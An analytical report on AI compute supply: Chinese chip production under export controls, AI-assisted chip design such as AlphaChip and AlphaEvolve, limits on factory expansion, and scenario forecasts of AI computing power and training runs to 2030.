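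Huawei's share is shrinking partly because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The Ascend 950PR, in mass production since March 2026, does up to 2 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Nvidia's Blackwell does 10 and its Rubin does 35. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the older H100 and the H200, while Feith says it is behind the H100. The choice of number format could explain the disagreement. The 950PR's 4-bit speed equals the H100's 8-bit speed, but the H100 has no special circuits for 4-bit numbers. If the 950PR, like Blackwell, is half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, it counts as only half an H100e.

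Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses a lot of electricity. Its data centres still can't match the largest American sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI's estimate of under 4% already counts Chinese HBM, stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and slower substitutes. China has made some progress, and Wccftech reports that the 950PR's 128 gigabytes of HBM come from Chinese factories. In *Escape Velocity*, the consulting firm Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in ordinary memory by 2027 and in HBM4-class memory by 2028. The HBM4 date looks optimistic, because Futurum also says Chinese HBM is a generation behind.

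Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use multiple patterning, which limits it to 7 nm and early 5 nm chips, according to Futurum. Outsiders can only model SMIC's yields, so estimates of its output are very uncertain. Even doubling its yield wouldn't double the number of finished accelerators if there were no memory to pair with the extra dies.

Huawei is trying to build the whole supply chain itself. It has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools to use and to copy, and has set up a company, SiCarrier, to make its own versions, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) still lists lithography equipment and memory among the hardest bottlenecks. Patel thinks China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. A few working machines wouldn't be enough for mass production. ASML's early EUV machines were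 slow, and the company had been shipping them for several years before high-volume production began around 2020.

### Do the controls slow China down or help Huawei?

The best evidence that the controls slow China is how hard its companies try to get American chips despite them. They asked for 3.4 million in six months, which would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk thinks they had in total. They also rent and smuggle chips in large numbers, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could meet their needs. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, summarised by TrendForce, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

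A lack of money also holds Chinese developers back. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. They would probably have less compute than their American rivals even without export controls.

Critics argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026. Huawei's AI chip revenue may reach $12 billion this year, up at least 60%, and it can invest the profits in better chips. US officials similarly defended allowing H200 sales by arguing that a complete ban would help Huawei, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

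Huawei's market share overstates its progress. Its $12 billion for the year is about a tenth of what Nvidia earned in one quarter of 2026. Because the market is short of chips, taking half of it doesn't mean Huawei can supply what Nvidia used to.

The Chinese government also favours Huawei for its own reasons. In September 2025, it reportedly barred companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Washington was willing to let them buy. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan describes an aggressive Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Selling China more American chips would therefore probably not stop that drive, though it might reduce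 Huawei's sales.

A ban on Nvidia chips sends Huawei more customers, but limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to serve them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened those limits, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026). Huawei is already short of memory, so extra customers can't increase its output much this year or next. Until at least 2028, the controls very likely deprive China of far more computing power than they help it produce. If CXMT then closes the memory gap, Huawei could start using the money and experience it gained from a protected market to make many more chips.

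## Could AI speed up the making of chips?

AI already helps engineers design chips, but no public measurement shows that it has made an AI accelerator much better or brought one to market much sooner. In future, it could add to the world's computing power by designing better chips or by working with robots to build more chip factories, though design looks much easier to speed up than construction. Either way, the extra computing power could run more AI, which could do more of the same work.

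### Two feedback loops

The research organisation Forethought calls these the chip technology and chip production feedback loops and treats improvements in AI software as a separate loop that needs no new hardware.

The chip technology loop has the shorter delay because existing factories can often make a new design. Commercial chips usually take 18 to 36 months to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Making, packaging and installing them takes several more months. If design takes 24 months and the later steps take 10, using AI to design chips ten times faster would shorten the whole cycle from 34 months to about 12, a speedup of less than three times. The chip production loop is slower because a new factory takes two to three years to build, and the companies that equip it have to expand too.

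A feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling of output makes the next one faster. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes two years.

| Each doubling takes | Time to grow 16-fold | Time to grow 256-fold |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter less time than the last | 5.5 years | 7 years |
| The same time | 8 years | 16 years |
| A quarter more time than the last | 11.5 years | 40 years |

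Whether AI accelerates progress in chip technology depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort so far improves chips by r doublings. Better chips let more AI researchers run. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1.

Past and planned improvements in chips give very different values of r. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled every two, so r was about 5. TSMC's plans from N2 to A13 would make logic only 1.3 times denser in four years, which is one doubling about every eleven years. If research effort still doubles every ten years, r is now slightly below 1. The true value is probably higher, because the computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown much faster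 than their density. But past research effort also included laboratories and test wafers, while AI would supply only the thinking.

If the factories and robots that make chips could build a complete copy of themselves in two years, chip output would double every two years. That growth rate is high but constant. It would rise only if later copies took less time to build, because the builders had learned from earlier ones or the robots had improved.

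Forethought has estimated that the software and chip loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. This estimate reflects physics more than what anyone knows how to build. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that today's type of silicon circuit might become about 200 times more efficient. At today's power per chip, running 100 times as many AI chips would need roughly as much electricity as the world now generates.

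### Is AlphaChip better than a human designer?

Before software can arrange the millions of small circuits on a chip, someone has to place the macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes energy. Google's AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a grid and learns, by reinforcement learning, to reduce a score:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

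Density is how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion is how many wires must run through the same space. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that the method matched or beat human experts in under six hours.

Google has used AlphaChip, its AI system for laying out chips, to design parts of its TPUs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. In a blind test they describe from 2020, Google's engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks. They preferred AlphaChip's to one commercial tool's by 13 to 4 and to another's by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google DeepMind claims in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that the layouts improved with each generation. All of this evidence comes from Google, which says that software licences forbid it to publish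 comparisons with commercial tools.

Outside researchers haven't been able to reproduce the advantage. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on public processor designs. Goldie and colleagues objected that an early version of this work had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is first trained on other chips, and had used too little computing power and old 45 and 12 nm manufacturing processes. Cheng and colleagues then added 7 nm designs and repeated the tests using Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many computer processes to gather training experience, and twice the recommended amount of training.

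AlphaChip did no better in the new results. Human experts produced better layouts in five of the six tests on large designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine tests, although AlphaChip did better on timing in most of them. A commercial tool from Cadence gave the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On one large design, the Cadence tool took 20 minutes, while AlphaChip took 64 hours on far more hardware.

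The retest addresses most, but not all, of the objections. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks, which Google hasn't released, than on public designs. Both sides also have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are good enough for a real TPU, but it doesn't show that they are better than those from the best commercial tools. Communications of the ACM reports that many outside experts have been asking for proof of that for more than three years.

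The choice between human and AlphaChip layouts makes little difference to computing power. On the six large tests, the human layouts used about 2 to 6% less power than AlphaChip's. Leading AI chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year, so even the largest of these differences equals about two months of normal progress. Saving engineers' time could matter more. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* claims that AlphaChip cut layout work from months to hours. But the human experts in the tests by Cheng and colleagues needed less than 12 hours per design, although those designs were simpler than a whole TPU.

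### AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In 2025, Google tried it on an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked.

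Google acknowledged at the time that another design tool, used later in the process, had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Yet Google Cloud advertises that the agent "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs".

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent of that name as a regular tool for TPU design. It quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that is now part of the next generation of TPUs. It gives no figures for area, power or speed, so outsiders can't tell whether the circuit matters.

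Google reports that its AI agent AlphaEvolve found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The agent also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. That code accounted for only about 5% of training time, so total training time fell by 1%. These are Google's own measurements. Software improvements like these take effect on existing chips, without waiting for new ones to be made.

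AlphaEvolve has also been used in chip manufacturing research. Google DeepMind reports that it made lithography simulations run several times faster at Substrate, a semiconductor company. Faster simulations let engineers test more ideas on a computer before trying them on a wafer.

### Agents that design a whole processor

*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) presented a processor that an AI method had generated in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The paper estimated that an equivalent human design would take about 5,000 hours of work. The processor ran about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

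In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a language-model agent from their start-up, Verkor, that turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The news aggregator daily.dev reported that nobody had manufactured it.

Comparing twelve hours with 18 to 36 months is misleading. Verkor's processor is a simple design of a kind engineers have built many times, and the simulation assumed a 7 nm process much newer than the Intel chip's. The agent also needed very exact instructions. When the specification set no target for clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) also mentions that the underlying models may have seen similar open-source processors in their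 training data, which could have helped the agent.

In about 80 hours, the second version of the agent built something harder, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the data that a chatbot stores about a conversation. Ready-made designs for this are presumably much rarer, so the result is better evidence of design ability, though it still comes from the company that sells the agent.

Small chips are also becoming cheap to design. Tom's Hardware reports that Verkor's first processor took "many tens of billions of tokens". Hsu (2026), who has no institutional affiliation, reports producing a similar layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes on one workstation with a $200-a-month AI subscription.

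People still make the important decisions in some of the latest work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents improved a processor by testing versions of it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The agents wrote and checked the design, while a human set the goals, suggested major changes, approved the work and decided when to stop. The project's record lists 115 simulations but only four runs on the physical board.

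If agents can do the same for accelerators, more companies could afford their own chips. A design that cost $50 million instead of $500 million would pay for itself after about 2,400 chips, if each chip saved its owner as much as a TPUv7 saves Google. But the new chips would compete with Nvidia's for the same wafers, memory and packaging, all of which are sold out. That shortage makes it hard to believe Sequoia Capital's claim, in its introduction of Ricursive's founders, that chip design is now the critical bottleneck for AI progress.

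### The case that factories can't go much faster

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory has argued that even very powerful AI would barely speed up manufacturing. He estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in the world's advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% a year to only about 17 or 18%, even with humanoid robots.

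His main argument is about yield. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Sensors miss some of the causes, and some defects appear only at full production volume. Engineers therefore run wafers, study the failures, adjust the machines and try again. This work has typically taken one to two years for a leading-edge process, or four to eight rounds if each round takes three months. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, but each round would still take about three months.

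He makes a similar point about construction and equipment. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, some faults in new machines appear only after weeks or months of running, and an EUV machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. He argues that robots wouldn't help much inside a factory because specialised machines already move and process the wafers. The people there mainly do maintenance, and companies can train technicians faster than anyone could build millions of robots.

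The mechanisms are convincing, but the 17 or 18% is a guess. The engineer gets it by assuming that AI would raise the 14% growth rate by 20 to 30% of its value. He says this assumption rests on his experience and his reading about how fast factories expand. He doesn't calculate how much time AI would save at each step.

His starting point also looks too low for the machines that matter most to AI. He says ASML makes about 65 EUV machines, but gives this as a quarterly figure in one place and an annual figure in another. ASML expects a total of 65 for 2026. If the company expands as planned and the world had about 275 machines at the start of that year, the installed number will grow around 25% a year through 2028. High demand has already produced faster growth than the engineer expected from superhuman office workers.

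His relative claim could still be right. Raising 25% annual growth by three tenths gives about 33%. After five years, the world would have a third more EUV machines than without AI, which would be useful but not explosive growth.

### What could money and skilled labour change?

The best reply is that many of these delays postpone a factory's first chip without limiting how many factories companies can build. A wafer may take months to finish, but a factory with wafers at every stage of production completes some every day. Concrete can harden at twenty sites at once. TSMC has already multiplied the number of factories it builds at once, which required only money and confidence in demand.

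Skilled labour limits some of the other steps, such as Zeiss's work on the optics for EUV machines. AI could teach new staff and take over much of the analysis, and capable robots might eventually do the precise physical work. Robots could also help build factories, because construction is much less automated than wafer processing. If AI became very profitable, its owners could pay suppliers to add spare capacity that would seem reckless to build today.

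This reply is weakest for the first few years. Zeiss would need new equipment as well as new workers, and someone would have to build the robots and show that they don't break machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The reply is much stronger over ten years or more, because companies would have time to expand every stage of the supply chain. The engineer's estimate covers only the first two or three years, so both sides could be right about different periods.

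The engineer says he would change his mind if ASML went from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make only about 110 a year by 2028. But output is already rising because customers are investing more, so a larger rise wouldn't show that AI was the cause. A better test is how long each step takes once AI does most of the engineering. If new factories then reach good yields in half as many rounds of test wafers, and suppliers such as Zeiss can double output in a year or two, abundant labour is removing the limits. If engineering becomes very cheap but a factory still takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach good yields, the engineer is right.

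## What does this imply for forecasts of computing power to 2030?

Buyers will probably get 20 to 67 times as much AI computing power in 2030 as they did in 2025. That means growth of 1.8x to 2.3x a year, somewhat slower than the current 2.5x. Chip factories could just about support the top of that range, but companies would have to invest several trillion dollars a year to pay for it. The largest training run is harder to forecast, because it also depends on how much of its computing power a laboratory puts into one model.

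### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system by comparing it with biology, for example with the computation a human brain does while growing up. She then asked when someone could afford that much:

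largest affordable training run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on one training run in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. These figures give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

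Cotra's growth assumptions for the years after 2025 look too low. They imply that the largest training run grows 1.9x a year, to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. Compute per dollar for AI chips has been rising 40 to 50% a year, compared with the 32% she assumed, and AI companies are increasing their spending much faster than she assumed. In 2022, she moved her median date for transformative AI from around 2050 to about 2040.

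Four years later, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* looked at physical limits instead of budgets. Training compute was growing about 4x a year, which would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each limit would allow:

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one US site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
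| Electricity across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between calculation steps | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because some training steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait. Larger models have more of these steps.

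Epoch AI based its estimate of the electricity needed on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that required 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama required, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size was feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit and chips the second.

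Training compute has followed the trend so far. If it grew 4x a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's forecasts for chips were too cautious, though. It expected the number of AI dies to grow by 30 to 100% a year, but the AI industry's use of logic wafers grew by about 130% in 2025. It also expected AI chips to take around a fifth of leading-edge wafers through 2030, but they already take more than half of TSMC's 3 nm output.

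The electricity forecast was too low as well. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. According to the *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the Europe 2031 scenario, AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If 70% of that was in the United States, American data centres had about 21 gigawatts and will probably pass 30 several years early. Electricity has therefore held AI back less than Epoch AI expected.

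The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of about 30 governments, gives similar figures for 2030. If the trend continues, the largest training run will use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, while chip supply could allow a run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The higher figure is 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range for what chip supply could allow but about twice its central estimate.

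### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's hardware forecast, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean got this rate by multiplying a 1.35x yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65x gain in chip production. He expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but lowered the production gain to 1.65x because newer packages and memory stacks are harder to make.

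The table compares Dean's forecast of yearly production with totals from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Year | Dean's forecast, H100e produced | Epoch AI's data, H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | About 5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | About 32 million, if sales grow 2.5x |
| 2027 | 60 million | – |

Dean's forecast was good and, if anything, a little low. With about 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, annual sales would need to grow by only half in 2027 for the total to reach the 100 million he forecast. He was also nearly right about the leading laboratory. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and that the leader's compute would grow 3.4x a year, which gives 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million.

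Dean was less accurate about power and wafers. He expected AI to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, about half of the 30 in the Europe 2031 forecast. His figure of 750 watts per H100e is reasonable for new Blackwell chips but too low for the older chips still in use. He also thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely before 2028, but wafers were already scarce in 2026. He expected wafer supply to slow production growth to 1.25x a year after 2027, which may still prove right.

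Most of the rapid AI progress in *AI 2027* comes from automating AI research, so an accurate hardware forecast is only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will happen.

Some newer forecasts are lower. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 now forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031 because of a shortage of EUV machines, in line with forthcoming work from the AI Futures Project. It estimates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The forecast therefore assumes that AI will get close to half of the world's EUV capacity and that no other shortage will matter much.

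The energy research firm EIR is more pessimistic and expects AI chip production to reach 25 gigawatts a year in 2030 (range 18 to 35), according to EnergyNow (2026). Dylan Patel thinks the industry will add that much in 2026 alone. EIR may be counting only the chips' own power, which is about half of what a data centre draws, but its forecast would still be low. EIR assumes that AI's share of EUV use will rise only from 20–25% in 2025 to about 30% in 2030. AI companies can easily outbid phone makers, so their share will probably grow more.

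### Why growth could slow

AI spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. The computing power of a frontier training system grew about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55x a year. If compute per dollar rose 40 to 50% a year, spending on the system must have grown 30- to 40-fold. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts cost about $60 billion at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. If spending grew by the same factor again by 2030, one training system would cost around $2 trillion.

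The author therefore expects slower growth after 2028. A comment on the same forum, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with the 5 gigawatts that the trend would give. It forecasts 5-gigawatt systems between 2029 and 2031, when an AI company would be spending at least $100 billion a year on training and inference. After that, training compute would grow little faster than hardware gets cheaper. These are one forum author's estimates, but faster growth would be hard to achieve without still more spending.

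The best reply is that AI revenue is also growing very quickly. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Almost no company with over $1 billion in revenue has ever grown this fast. This growth gives investors good reason to keep paying for now, but it can't last either. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was at least $67 billion by August 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2029, or 6% of today's American economy.

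AI companies have also grown by taking chip capacity from other industries. If their use of leading-edge wafers keeps doubling every year, there will be none left to take by around 2029, and further growth will have to wait for new factories.

#### Longer waits for larger projects

Larger investments in computing power also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a laboratory has to wait at each level of investment.

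| Investment in compute | What the laboratory needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

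On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next one, so longer construction postpones every later decision too. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute and was increasing it 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035, growing about 1.5x a year on average.

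There is no sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

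This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies planned the data centres that opened in 2026 a year or two beforehand. A more serious problem for the argument is that investors don't always wait for results. Nvidia has committed to buy parts years in advance, and OpenAI has signed five-year contracts for capacity. Some projects also go much faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months, but still expects compute growth to slow.

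If a laboratory's total compute grew more slowly, it could still increase its training compute 5x a year for another year or two by using less compute for other work, but this would only postpone the slowdown. Lengthening training runs can't sustain that growth for long either. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4x a year and should reach nine months around 2027. Beyond nine months, waiting for better chips and algorithms makes more sense than continuing the run. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

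#### Toby Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said in a 2026 forum discussion that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027. His argument is more about how much improvement extra compute brings than about how many chips companies can get. Reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little added compute only while it was a tiny part of training, and customers have to pay for the extra computation a reasoning model uses every time they use it.

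Ord is right that developers can't repeat the cheap part of the increase, but they can still train larger models. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the Abilene site could pre-train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. The price of a given level of performance also keeps falling, so expensive reasoning gets cheaper after a year or so. Progress in 2027 will therefore depend partly on chips that companies have already bought, and a slowdown due to hardware seems more likely from 2028 or 2029.

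### Three scenarios for 2030

A forecast of compute sales needs two growth rates, one for spending on chips and one for compute per dollar. In 2025, buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips and got about 13 million H100e of compute. The fast scenario assumes that growth continues at its average rate since 2022, and the other two assume that both rates fall.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
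| Yearly growth in spending on chips | 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.45x | 1.5x |
| Yearly growth in compute sold | 1.8x | 2.3x | 3.3x |
| Compute sold in 2030, relative to 2025 | 20x | 67x | 390x |
| H100e sold in 2030 | 260 million | 870 million | 5.1 billion |
| Spending on chips in 2030 | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| IT power of the chips sold in 2030 | 45 GW | 150 GW | 870 GW |

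To convert compute into power, assume that the chips sold in 2025 needed about 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, slightly more than a GB200 does. The 13 million H100e then needed about 12 gigawatts. If efficiency improves 40% a year, chips in 2030 will do 5.4 times as much computing per watt. The middle scenario gives

12 GW × 67 / 5.4 ≈ 150 GW

If compute sold grows 2.5x, the same method gives about 21 gigawatts for 2026, at the low end of Patel's estimate of 20 to 30.

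#### Could chipmakers supply the chips?

The slow scenario is well below Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, and the fast one is more than four times that ceiling. The middle scenario is also below 200 gigawatts, but it falls within a more realistic range for the ceiling, about 105 to 180 gigawatts, which allows for the EUV machines other industries will use.

A calculation from wafer supply gives a similar result. Patel's figures imply about 61,000 leading-edge wafers per gigawatt, so 150 gigawatts would take 9.2 million. The world made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. If supply grows 20% a year, it will reach 9.5 million in 2030, and AI would need nearly all of it. At 30% growth, AI would need about two thirds. The fast scenario would take 53 million wafers, several times the total supply in either case.

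The fast scenario could stay under 200 gigawatts only if chips became about 90% more efficient each year for five years, rather than 40%. Companies could reduce the gap by moving to even shorter number formats, but that would mostly change how they count operations.

With a ceiling of 105 to 200 gigawatts, compute sold could grow about 2.2x to 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2030, so the factories could support close to today's growth for a few more years. After that, growth would fall unless ASML expanded much faster. Adding about 110 EUV machines a year to around 700 existing ones would increase capacity by 16% a year, and with better chips, compute would grow about 1.6x a year.

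Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, looked at a different limit, the number of skilled people who can expand production. They conclude that the world is unlikely to accumulate more than 10³⁶ FLOP of computing capacity by 2034. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit rate would do about 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it would take about 16 trillion of them to do 10³⁶ FLOP in that time. This ceiling rules out some extreme scenarios but doesn't help choose between these three.

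#### Could anyone pay for them?

Money is probably a tighter limit than factories. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes much more than the chips, the world would have to invest $2.2 trillion in 2030 in the slow scenario and $7.5 trillion in the middle one. The fast scenario would require $43 trillion, about a third of the world's current economic output. Patel's figure may be too high. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend around $730 billion in 2026, when the world should add about 25 gigawatts, which suggests a cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt. Even at that cost, the middle scenario would require $4.5 trillion, or 15% of the American economy.

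Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. The next table shows how many gigawatts they could buy at different rates of spending growth after 2027, at $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Growth in investment after 2027 | Investment in 2030 | Power added in 2030 | Compute sold, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 trillion | 23–39 GW | 10–17x |
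| 30% a year | $2.6 trillion | 51–85 GW | 23–38x |
| 50% a year | $3.9 trillion | 79–131 GW | 35–59x |

The second row seems the most likely. It implies that compute sold roughly doubles each year, or grows about 32-fold over five years. If the boom ended in 2027 and investment then stayed level, the result would be below the slow scenario. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy organisation, takes a similarly moderate view. It argues in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that demand after 2030 could be higher than expected.

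These results depend far more on spending than on chip improvement. Giving the middle scenario the fast scenario's growth in compute per dollar raises its 67-fold increase to 80-fold. Giving it the fast scenario's growth in spending instead raises the increase to about 330-fold.

The slow scenario also assumes a sharper slowdown than its average growth rate suggests, because 2026 is nearly over and sales have been growing about 2.5x a year. Sales would have to grow only 1.7x a year from 2027 to 2030 to end up at 20x. Reaching 390x would take growth of 3.5x a year over the same period, faster than at any time since 2024.

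### How large could a training run be?

A run during 2030 uses chips sold by the end of 2029. The scenarios differ much less in total sales by then than in yearly sales for 2030, because they have had less time to diverge and their totals all include the same older chips.

The share of those chips used to train one model is much less certain. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and companies had bought about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024. The first estimate in the table assumes that the ratio of training compute to chips bought stays the same. The second assumes that a laboratory controls a fifth of the world's chips and uses half of them on one run for six months, at 40% of peak speed.

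| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e sold by the end of 2029 | 310 million | 660 million | 2.2 billion |
| Largest run at Grok 4's share, FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest run on a tenth of all chips, FLOP | 4 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

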